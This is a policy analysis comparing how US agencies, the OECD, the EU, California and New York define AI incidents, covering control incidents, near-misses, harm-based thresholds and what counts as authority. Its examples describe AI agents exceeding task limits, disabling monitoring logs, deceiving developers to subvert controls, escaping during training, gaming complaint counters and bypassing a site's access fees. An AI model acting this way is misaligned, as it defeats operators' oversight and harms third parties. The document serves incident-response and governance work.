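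These events have little in common except that nobody compromised the AI system's own security. A state that hacks through a chatbot is an attacker in the ordinary sense, and its victims would already treat the attack as a cybersecurity incident. The help-desk agent, however, has no hostile person behind it. Raunak and Cihon also suggested that the category might cover only some harms, such as those to national security and public safety, which would again exclude the case of the four hundred chairs.

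NIST presented all this as a proposal. Both definitions were working definitions, and NIST asked on one slide whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether the resulting incidents were "any different". But it had already organised the day around the split, and even the afternoon's discussion groups followed it on the published agenda.

At the workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, showed a different scheme from its 2021 white paper, which put everything under one heading, "AI Incident", and then divided it by intention. Unauthorised decisions, user error and discrimination were classed as unintentional, and data poisoning and model theft as intentional. Under this scheme, an agent exceeding its task and an attacker poisoning a model are both AI incidents. The scheme is simpler to explain than NIST's, but it has no obvious place for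 a criminal's use of a model that is working normally.

### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a definition of a "control incident", a category specific to AI agents. The actor is one or more agents, and the agencies explain that a single agent system may contain many smaller agents and the software that coordinates them. One control incident can therefore involve a whole group of agents.

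The agents must take "significant uninstructed actions", so a bad answer presumably does not count unless the agent acts on it. "Significant" excludes trivial departures, though the agencies have left a scale of severity for future work. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

The actions must also compromise a limit. The agencies list explicit or implicit policies, controls and security measures. A policy might be a rule against contacting suppliers, and a control might be an account that cannot send email. Only limits "imposed by the operator" count. If a website's owner forbids automated visitors and an agent visits anyway, it has broken a limit only if the operator told it, or plainly expected it, to respect such rules.

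Finally, the limit must serve one of two purposes, "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". Task scope is what work the operator wants done and where. Oversight is people's ability to watch an agent, correct it and stop it. A rule about house style serves neither purpose, so an agent that ignores it does not cause a control incident. An agent that switches off the log its operator uses to follow its actions probably does cause one, even if it finishes the task flawlessly. The statutory definition does not mention oversight. It would cover the missing log only if the operator had a security rule about it or if losing the log jeopardized a system or its information.

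The definition does not require damage, a breach or an affected third party. The agencies include actions during an agent's development and evaluation as well as its use, so a control incident can occur entirely within a laboratory's test environment.

The purchasing agent's order of chairs could count as a control incident even if it doesn't meet the policy test. The instruction not to place orders is probably not a security policy, but it clearly defines the scope of the task, and the agencies name unauthorised financial transactions as a possible control incident. Whether the order qualifies would depend mainly on whether it was significant.

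### Near-misses

The agencies also defined a near-miss as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose the purchasing agent had submitted the order, and the supplier's website had rejected it because the company's credit had run out. The operator's limit on the task would have failed, and only luck would have prevented the purchase. This would be a near-miss, although one could argue that the attempt was already a control incident, because the agencies do not define "compromise".

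The agencies are interested in near-misses because these may reveal weak controls before anything serious happens. They would like organisations to share information about near-misses voluntarily with NIST and NSA after making any legally required reports, according to the National Law Review.

The statutory definition classifies imminent jeopardy and imminent violations as incidents, whereas the October scheme classifies an imminent risk only as a near-miss. The new category is therefore narrower in this respect, and a company that replaced the old category with it might respond less urgently to some events than it does today. However, "reasonably foreseeable" covers more remote risks than "imminently" does, and resembles "potentially" in the older FIPS 200 wording.

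### Targets and sources

The agencies' contrast between the target of a cybersecurity incident and the source of a control incident does not separate events into two groups, because every cyberattack has both something it affects and somewhere it comes from.

The agencies accept that the two categories can overlap. In their example, an agent compromises an outsider's information system without anyone's authorisation or direction. The operator has a control incident, because its agent went outside its task, and the outsider has a cybersecurity incident. The Mitiga executive who wrote for TechRadar likewise says that, for the company whose system an agent enters, the event is simply an intrusion, which the company should report to CISA and the police like any other. Since both labels can be correct, "control incident" works better as an additional description of an event than as a category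 that excludes cybersecurity incidents.

Other control incidents have nothing to do with computer security, and these give the agencies their best reason for a new term. Besides unauthorised payments and messages, the agencies mention agents that operate physical machinery without authorisation or exploit a weakness that somebody introduced by mistake. They do not explain why the last example is in a list of actions "outside of cyber domains", which is puzzling because a weakness such as a misconfigured server is a cyber matter.

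A written security policy can cover payments and messages, but defenders of the existing definitions have more difficulty with machinery. Suppose an agent running a warehouse moves a loaded forklift into an aisle that the operator had reserved for people. The forklift's software works, its data are correct, and the rule about the aisle is a safety rule, so it would be hard to call this a violation of a security policy. Under the October definition, the agent has taken an uninstructed action outside its task, which is a control incident if the action was significant.

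### From harm to broken limits

Between May and October, NIST changed the basis of its category from harm to broken limits, a larger change than the new working term suggests. The table applies the three US definitions to invented cases. The results are interpretations of the wording, and the agencies have not ruled on any of these cases.

| Event | JCDC playbook, January 2025 | AI-induced incident, May 2026 | Control incident, October 2026 |
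|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a company's AI model | Yes | No | No |
| A stranger's planted text makes an agent forward invoices | Yes | No, NIST lists it as an attack on AI | No, an adversary directed it |
| A criminal plans a fraud with a chatbot's help | No | Yes, if the fraud causes harm | No |
| A chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient falls ill | No | Yes | Probably not, because it took no action |
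| An agent with full authority over prices halves them all by mistake | No | Yes, if lost revenue counts as harm | Probably not, because it stayed within its task |
| A purchasing agent places an order against its instructions | No | Yes, if the cost counts as harm | Yes, if the order is significant |
| An agent switches off the log that its operator watches, and nothing else happens | Arguable | No | Yes, if the action is significant |

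Only one case in the table, the unwanted order, clearly fits both the May and October categories. The pricing agent causes a loss without exceeding its authority, which is the kind of event that troubled the Gartner analyst in the previous section. The agent that switches off its log exceeds its authority without causing a loss.

Reward hacking, which Raunak and Cihon listed as a malfunction, meets the October definition in some cases but not in others. The help-desk agent's job was to close complaints, so it may have broken no limit by closing them, even if its work was useless. If it had altered the software that counts the complaints, it would have gone outside its task. An operator who relies only on the October definition will miss some of the behaviour that NIST was worried about in May.

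A test based on limits makes sense for the people who train and evaluate agents, because it lets them start investigating before anyone is harmed. Investigators found no harm from the agents' unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, so none of those actions would be an AI-induced incident under the May wording, though a laboratory would surely want to investigate them.

But the operator is often the only party that knows what the agent's limits were. The furniture supplier can work out what four hundred returned chairs cost, but without seeing the instruction that the agent ignored, it cannot tell whether the cause was a control incident, an employee's mistake or a customer's change of mind.

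### A voluntary text for AI developers

The agencies give ten key practices alongside the definition, advising organisations to restrict and monitor their agents, prepare their staff, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity, verify containment before restarting, and inform affected parties, government and the public.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. In a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA, CISA specified agents "with reduced safeguards" that companies have not yet released, and other high-risk systems that the public cannot use. The practices "may also apply" to deployers, meaning organisations that use such agents in their own work. The purchasing agent's operator is a deployer at most, and an ordinary purchasing agent may not be capable enough for the practices to apply. The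 Mitiga executive complains that only a handful of laboratories build these systems while tens of thousands of companies use them. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST said future phases may deal with agentic AI, so some of those companies may get their own guidance later.

The practices are voluntary, so no company breaks a rule by ignoring the term "control incident". *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) still calls them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test AI models. A summary by lawyers in the National Law Review notes that the agencies expressly did not intend the practices as legal or compliance guidance. It nevertheless predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the two new definitions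 will turn up in contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that opponents demand in lawsuits. The forecast comes from lawyers who advise on such matters, but it is plausible, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless will look for a written standard, and there are few others for agents.

### NIST's plan for SP 800-61

NIST published its report on the May workshop, Internal Report 8621 (IR 8621), on 2 November 2026. NIST's bulletin announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), says that more than 400 people took part in the workshop and lists updates to SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work.

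The planned Part A on cybersecurity incidents and the possible Part B on misuse and malfunction closely match the two categories that Raunak and Cihon proposed in May. MeriTalk also reports plans for a separate document of voluntary principles for highly capable agents that act outside their task during training and evaluation. These plans match the practices that the three agencies had released two weeks earlier.

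Control incidents therefore have their own document, separate from SP 800-61, but an agent's uninstructed action could also fall under Part B if it might cause harm. NIST has not decided how the two would fit together. It has not committed to Part B either, and the road map has no deadlines.

IR 8621 gives a fairly strong reason for the work: traditional response life cycles, built for conventional software, "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". Participants were also concerned about speed, because an automated attack or a failing agent may do its damage before a person can react. And a technically secure system can still cause harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision, which protection against intruders will not prevent.

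Even Saul, the AWS executive who defended continuity at the workshop, conceded part of this. In his abstract, which NIST (2026) published beforehand, he calls the four-phase life cycle "proven" but adds that each phase "requires rethinking" when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. He also says that organisations are introducing AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans.

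### Japan's reasons for extending SP 800-61

The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute reached a similar conclusion in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, published in January 2026, four months before the NIST workshop. Raunak and Cihon listed the book at the workshop among the existing resources. The institute argues that SP 800-61 falls short for AI in two ways, which it calls the "unobservable" and the "uncontrollable".

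The first problem is detection. Conventional monitoring works because an ordinary information system's components change little, so its designers can decide in advance what counts as an anomaly and which logs to keep. But an AI system's internal state and the outside services it depends on can change each time it produces a result. An agent plans, calls services and updates its memory over many steps, so investigators may be unable to tell which decision went wrong. They often cannot reproduce the behaviour afterwards.

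Incidents involving AI agents are also harder to contain. Responders normally stop or isolate one unit, such as a server, an account or a part of the network. An agent's model, data and outside services are so closely connected that it is hard to choose the right unit. If responders choose one that is too small, the problem continues. The institute fears that they will more often shut down everything and interrupt unrelated work.

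The institute illustrates this with a fictional company whose planning agent reads an external report and, overnight, ships goods that nobody had ordered it to ship. The developer says the model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the investigation stalls because nobody kept the right records. The cause was a prompt injection, so this would not be a control incident under the US definition.

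Some of the institute's reasoning is too sweeping. It writes that AI "autonomously updates and evolves during operation", but most language models in use do not change between releases, although an agent's memory, documents and tools do. It also attributes the old four phases to Revision 3 of SP 800-61, which is organised around six functions. Its scenarios are invented, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how often it occurs. However, its points about evidence and containment do not depend on any of this, and two practitioners at NIST's workshop raised much the same difficulties.

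Both points are about how to respond, and the same team could address them under the existing definition. The institute nevertheless defines "incident" and "AI incident" separately. For the first it uses the statutory wording from the United States. It defines the second as an event in which an AI system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or an organisation. The second definition is even broader than NIST's May category and much vaguer than the October one, since two companies could easily disagree about what society tolerates.

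### Whether two categories split one team

The Japanese AI Safety Institute describes its framework for AI incidents as an overlay on the existing response process, so a team doesn't have to choose a category before it responds. The institute says that an AI incident need not be recognisable as one when it happens, and that in many cases the ordinary process will detect it as a cybersecurity incident and later analysis will point to the AI system. Fire services similarly send the same crew to every fire, and an investigator decides afterwards whether it was arson or an accident. This answers the objection from defenders of the existing definitions that a team with two plans would have to find the cause of an alarm before it knew how to respond.

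The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have so far taken the same approach, building their practices on SP 800-61 and the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST is considering making Part B a second half of the guide that response teams already use. A workshop had separate discussion groups, but this does not require anyone to hire separate teams.

The category starts to matter after the first response, because some of the later work is different. After an intrusion, the team closes the gap, changes the passwords and resumes normal work, but closing the gap may not be enough when an agent has escaped during training. The National Law Review describes a practice for this situation that the agencies call "training-safe recovery". Developers should restart in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes similar behaviour harder to detect. They should also check whether similar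 agents have done the same thing. A responder who saw the event only as an acceptable use policy violation would have no particular reason to do either.

When organisations share information voluntarily, the agencies also want them to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. Forms designed for intrusions have no natural place for those details.

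The objection still has some force early in an investigation. An action that an adversary directed is not a control incident, so a team cannot confirm the label until it has ruled out prompt injection, which may take days. The team can open the case as a suspected control incident and correct the label later, just as it would if an apparent theft turned out to be a mistake. This works only if the same people keep the case. At a large AI developer, the security staff and the researchers who train the models may belong to different departments, so changing the label could move the case from one department to the other partway through. The single coordinated entity that Nelson and colleagues recommend for large organisations would also help here.

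The growing number of terms is a bigger problem than the number of teams. US agencies now use the terms "AI cybersecurity incident", "AI-induced incident" and "control incident", and In-Q-Tel and the Japanese institute define "AI incident" differently. Participants at NIST's workshop asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. They don't have them yet, so a responder who receives a report of an "AI incident" still has to ask the sender what happened.

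## The case for defining incidents by harm

Supporters of a third view count an event as an incident if it harmed people, property, rights or the environment, whether or not the agent broke a limit or anyone breached a system. The furniture supplier in the earlier example could judge the harm from the cost of four hundred returned chairs, without knowing what instructions the purchasing agent had. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York mostly take this approach, though they differ over how much harm is enough.

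### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposed its definitions in 2024. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI website, experts and government officials deliberated for more than 18 months. They defined an AI incident as something that happens, once or over a series of events, when an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

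- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event can meet this definition without an attacker, a breach or a broken policy. NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident covers the same sources of harm. Because of the word "indirectly", harm that passes through a person also counts, such as when a nurse gives a patient a drug dose that a chatbot invented.

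The definition has no minimum severity, because the OECD has separate terms for serious AI incidents and AI disasters. The order for four hundred chairs would therefore qualify if the supplier's loss counts as harm to property. It probably does, since the article lists economic harm as a type of harm and mentions financial loss as a measurable harm.

An AI hazard is an event that could cause harm but has not. techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* quotes the definition for serious cases, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. Suppose an agent at a waterworks changes a chemical setting that its operator told it to leave alone. The event is a hazard if an engineer notices the change before the water leaves the plant, but an incident if people drink the water and fall ill, even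 though the agent did the same thing in both cases.

An agent that breaks its limits but hurts nobody therefore causes a hazard at most, unless it violates human rights or a law that protects rights. The OECD counts those violations as harms in themselves. An event with no such violation is not even a hazard if none of the listed harms could plausibly have followed.

These definitions are not binding. According to its abstract, the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

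### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar list with a higher threshold. Point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

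The resemblance to the OECD's list is deliberate. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidelines on incident reporting, states the aim of aligning with the OECD's framework wherever possible. But the adjectives "serious" and "irreversible" exclude many events. A power cut that engineers reverse within an hour is arguably not irreversible, and an unwanted order of four hundred chairs would hardly count as serious harm to property.

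Unlike the other results, breaking a law that protects fundamental rights is something an agent might do without injuring anyone or damaging anything. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an agent that opened strangers' medical files might cause a serious incident even if nothing else happened to the patients. Apart from such cases, the definition does not cover an agent that breaks its operator's limits and hurts nobody, and it has no counterpart to the OECD's hazard.

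The Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the second duty. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls the code's Commitment 9 the EU's most operationally detailed instrument on reporting incidents.

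The code mostly follows the harms in the Act, but its reporting timetable also lists serious cybersecurity breaches. These include a model copying out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The code can therefore cover such a breach before anyone is hurt, but it does not obviously cover an agent that breaks its limits by ordering chairs or switching off a log.

### Which European duties apply now

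The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. For high-risk systems, Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. But six days before that, an EU amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems, including nearly all the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

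Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to report serious incidents, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. A regulator probably could not hold any provider to the duty before December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the definition of a serious incident.

It did change where some reports go. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a Portuguese law firm's summary, providers of high-risk systems under the exclusive competence of the AI Office, part of the European Commission, must report directly to that office. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that this competence covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. An AI company that sells a recruitment agent based on its own model would report to the AI Office, for example.

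### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's governor signed the state legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also called Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents".

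New York passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025 and then rewrote it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened a veto unless lawmakers replaced the whole text with California's, and the resulting compromise took much of its text from the Californian law. The two states now use essentially the same definition, but only California's duty currently applies. New York's begins on 1 January 2027, according to the consolidated text of the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026).

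The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer under certain conditions.

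A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

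Loss of control, which the New York act does not define, counts by itself as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. An agent that ignored every order to stop and ran for a week on somebody else's servers would not meet this condition if nobody was killed or injured.

Deception is the only one of the four that can apply when nobody has come to harm, and its conditions are strict. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so misleading a customer or an outsider is not enough. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

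If an agent switches off the log that its developer uses to monitor it and then reports that the log is running, this could be a critical safety incident, but only if it also shows that a disaster on the scale described above has become materially more likely. The deception requirement is not met if the agent makes no attempt to hide what it did, or if it misleads only a company that rents it rather than its developer. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceived its developer during a test of hacking skill could still meet the definition.

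Both laws also apply only to a small group of companies. A model is a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, and the reporting duty falls on the developer. A company that uses somebody else's model to buy furniture has no duty under either law.

### What New York removed from its law

The first version of the RAISE Act came much closer to covering agents that exceed their instructions. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the bill defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm, its term for harm on a very large scale, or any of four events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

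The first of those events was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". This is close to what NIST, NSA and CISA later called an uninstructed action, in October 2026. The others were theft, escape or misuse of a model's weights; critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorised use of a model.

The original wording did not require deception or injury. If a model openly entered an outsider's computer during a test, the developer would have had to report the event as long as it was good evidence of greater danger. Under the amended wording, the same event counts only if deception, injury or a catastrophe accompanies it. The chair order would not have been reportable under either version, because it is not evidence about the risk of mass casualties.

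Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to external systems. Such access is not on the list of critical safety incidents that California and New York now share. A developer could reasonably conclude that no critical safety incident had occurred, unless it found that its model had deceived it in the way the law describes or that someone had been harmed.

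New York still addresses broken limits outside its incident reports. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. Officials may learn from these summaries about behaviour that never appears in an incident report. But a quarterly summary is a poor substitute for a prompt report if the behaviour is still going on.

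### Two broader definitions

In-Q-Tel, the investor whose 2021 scheme put attacks and accidents under one heading, includes potential harm in its definition of an AI incident. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) defines an incident as an event, intentional or unintentional, that is caused by an AI system's "undesirable or unexpected behavior" and directly or indirectly causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property". An agent that breaks its limits without harming anyone meets this definition if it could have caused harm. The definition therefore covers both what the OECD calls incidents and what it calls hazards.

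In-Q-Tel had reason to include accidents, because its 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents with the law firm BNH.AI found that 95% were unintentional, meaning that they did not involve an attacker. The incidents dated from 1988 to 2021, before companies used today's agents, so the figure cannot show what share of current incidents involve attackers. The incidents also came from public media reports, and journalists may find a discriminatory hiring tool easier to write about than a stolen model, which its owner would want to keep secret. Even so, a definition limited to attacks would have missed about 160 of the 169 cases.

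A report from RAND, a US research organisation, covers much graver events. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, "leading to unintended and ...". Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds at the time for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

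Their definition requires both a broken limit and consequences that are at least potentially catastrophic. It may therefore cover an agent that has escaped its operator's control but not yet hurt anyone, though not one whose escape could never have caused more than a few hours of lost work.

The table compares the definitions on this one question. The answers are readings of the wording, and no court has tested them.

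| Definition | Status | Does it reach an agent that breaks its limits but hurts nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Not law | Only if it violates human rights or breaks a law protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
| OECD, AI hazard | Not law | Yes, if harm could plausibly follow |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Applies to the most capable general-purpose models; largely without effect for high-risk systems until December 2027 | Only if it infringes a law protecting fundamental rights |
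| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | As under the Act, and also if it causes a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if it deceives its developer and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York, original RAISE Act | Repealed | Yes, if there is demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | As in California |
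| In-Q-Tel | Guidance | Yes, if there is potential harm |
| RAND | Research | Arguably, if the consequences could be catastrophic |

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can often recognise harm without the operator's help. New York's law relies partly on this by letting members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents to the state. Members of the public could report an injury, but they would be unlikely to notice that a model had deceived its developer.

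People can also record harm before anyone has explained it. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, slides for NIST's May workshop, Turri (2026) notes that it is difficult to work out an AI system's underlying behaviour and causes from what observers can see. Brennen warns that understanding the cause of a failure can take weeks. A death or a flooded warehouse is obvious on the first day, but a category that depends on whether an adversary directed the agent has to remain provisional until investigators know the cause.

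A harm-based definition also covers affected third parties. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that ordinary security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a weakness in a system and a victim who operates that system. Safety work, by contrast, is meant to protect outsiders from the AI system. The safety description fits much better when an agent harms a stranger while acting for its operator.

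Legislators can also more easily justify requiring a company to report that its product killed someone than requiring it to report that its software ignored an instruction, particularly when the company wrote the instruction and could have made it looser. A test based on harm covers cases that a test based on limits misses, such as the agent from the previous section that halved every price while staying within its authority.

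Yet victims may not recognise that an AI agent caused the harm. The furniture supplier can see its loss, but because the order came from a valid account, it may never learn that an AI agent placed it. It will probably blame a careless buyer. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from public sources, cannot include an event that nobody has connected with AI. A count of incidents by harm will therefore be more reliable for chatbots and self-driving cars, where people know they are dealing with AI, than for agents that work through ordinary business accounts.

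### Harm comes late

A more serious problem is that a definition based on actual harm gives no warning. Investigators found no harm from the 19 unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, so none of them would be an AI incident in the OECD's sense unless it violated somebody's rights. A laboratory that counted only incidents would record none from the exercise, even though the same actions could cause a disaster on a less robust system.

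For the gravest events, a response that waits for harm may come too late to work. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They want developers to set out in advance when to escalate a concern, and governments to consider mandatory reporting of risks as well as incidents.

Evidence may also disappear. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may run out before anyone recognises an attack prepared in small steps. The same could happen without an attacker. If an agent makes a small unauthorised change to a maintenance schedule in January and a machine fails in September, investigators may have no record of what the agent did. The Digital Omnibus postponed the logging rules, among others, so for now many companies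 do not have to keep even six months of records under the Act.

### Adding hazards and near-misses

Supporters of the harm-based view can answer that they never meant to ignore warnings. The OECD defined hazards alongside incidents so that warnings would be covered, and an organisation can collect reports of both. Pustozerova and colleagues agree that near-misses can be a valuable source of learning. Turri suggests aviation as a model because the industry systematically collects and investigates reports on everything from loading to disembarkation, and lets people report in confidence. She also proposes an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a register of AI systems, compiled before anything goes wrong, that could help detect early signs of trouble.

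This is a good answer to the objection that harm comes late, but it is broad. Almost any capable agent with access to a company's email "could plausibly" send something harmful, and the OECD's wording covers the development of an AI system as well as its use. Reporting every such possibility would repeat the problem with the word "potentially" in FIPS 200, so an organisation would need a rule for deciding which harmless events to report.

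Any such rule is likely to depend on the limits set on the agent. To judge how close the waterworks came to poisoning its customers, an investigator has to know which settings the agent was supposed to leave alone, what it changed, and whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm. The operator holds most of that information, so outsiders cannot apply the definition on their own once it includes hazards. The harm-based view then loses some of its main advantage over the October definition of a control incident.

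The harm-based view can still help with the severity scale that NIST, NSA and CISA left for later, because the harm an action could have caused is an obvious basis for rating it. An agent that changes a chemical setting and an agent that orders too many chairs have both exceeded their task, but they differ in how much harm they could have caused other people.

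## When an agent with valid access acts without authority

An agent that changes a chemical setting at a waterworks usually does so through an account its operator gave it, and the control system accepts the change because the account has permission to make it. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the agent had authority. The jeopardy test excludes most agent misbehaviour if a working login gives authority for everything it makes possible, but includes much of it if authority has to cover the particular act.

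### Permission, intent and consent

Technical permission is what a system lets an account do. Most systems check whose account is making a request (authentication) and then whether that account may do what it requests (authorisation). According to TechInformed, NIST's guidance on zero trust calls for both checks before any access. Under zero trust, nobody gets access merely for being inside the company's network. But these checks don't usually cover why an account is making a request. An account that may delete rows from a customer table can generally delete one duplicate or every row in the table.

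The operator's intent is what the operator wants the agent to do with that permission. The purchasing agent had a buyer's account and could place orders, but the operator wanted it only to compare offers. That limit was in the task instructions but not in the supplier's system.

The system owner's consent is what the owner agrees to let others do on the system. A company that runs an agent on its own database is both the agent's operator and the system's owner. When the agent uses somebody else's website, the operator and the owner are different, and the agent may have approval from only one of them.

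Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee, while a researcher at Anthropic, the model's developer, was using the model. The server returned the data, so the model had permission in the technical sense, but the agency had not consented to give the data away. The researcher presumably wanted the data, but did not necessarily want the model to get it without paying.

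An operator can also approve something that the owner of the affected system would never accept. The Mitiga executive recalls in TechRadar that some of Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. If an operator orders an agent to break into a simulated server and the server turns out to be real, the agent has the operator's approval but not the owner's. The October definition of a control incident counts only limits that the operator imposed, so it fits this situation badly.

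Security specialists try to match technical permission to intent as closely as possible. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies' October practices call for operators to limit each agent's access to what its task needs. In his slides for NIST's May workshop, Saul (2026) advised organisations to catalogue the roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens through which their AI systems act. Under the guidance that TechInformed describes, operators would tie each agent's identity to an authorised role and refuse access to any unregistered agent.

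An operator that restricted its agent's permissions well would seldom have to argue about whether an action was authorized, because most unwanted actions would fail. But permissions can't express every limit. An agent that answers customers needs permission to send email, and no setting reliably separates a useful reply from a message the operator would never have approved.

### Two readings of "lawful authority"

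The phrase "without lawful authority" in the jeopardy test has two plausible readings. On the access reading, an agent has authority if it is allowed to enter the system and use the relevant function. On the act reading, it has authority only if someone entitled to decide has approved the act, or acts of that kind. An agent that empties a customer table without approval, using an account with permission to delete rows, has authority on the access reading but not on the act reading.

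The statute's structure gives some support to the access reading, because Congress dealt with broken rules separately in the policy test. If an act lacked authority whenever it broke the operator's rules, the jeopardy test would cover many of the same cases, and lawyers generally avoid interpretations that make part of a provision redundant. But the two tests can overlap without either being redundant. Under the act reading, the jeopardy test also covers cases where nobody wrote a rule, such as an agent that empties a table no policy mentions.

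The problem with the act reading is that almost every mistake that endangers data would be unauthorised, because nobody approves mistakes. The phrase would then exclude little apart from planned maintenance and other risks that someone had accepted in advance. Congress may have wanted to exclude only those, but that isn't explicit in the wording.

On either reading, the agent's authority must be "lawful", and an operator can't give its agent authority that the operator lacks. If a company tells its agent to enter a stranger's server, that does not make the entry lawful. The authority would have to come from the server's owner or from the law, for example through a warrant.

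### Van Buren and the licence plate

Courts have faced a similar question about people. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer and obtains information.

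In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Van Buren had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. She compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren was entitled to retrieve licence-plate records, so his improper purpose did not matter. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that permission depends on the circumstances. He wrote that a valet may drive a customer's car to park it but may not take it for a joyride.

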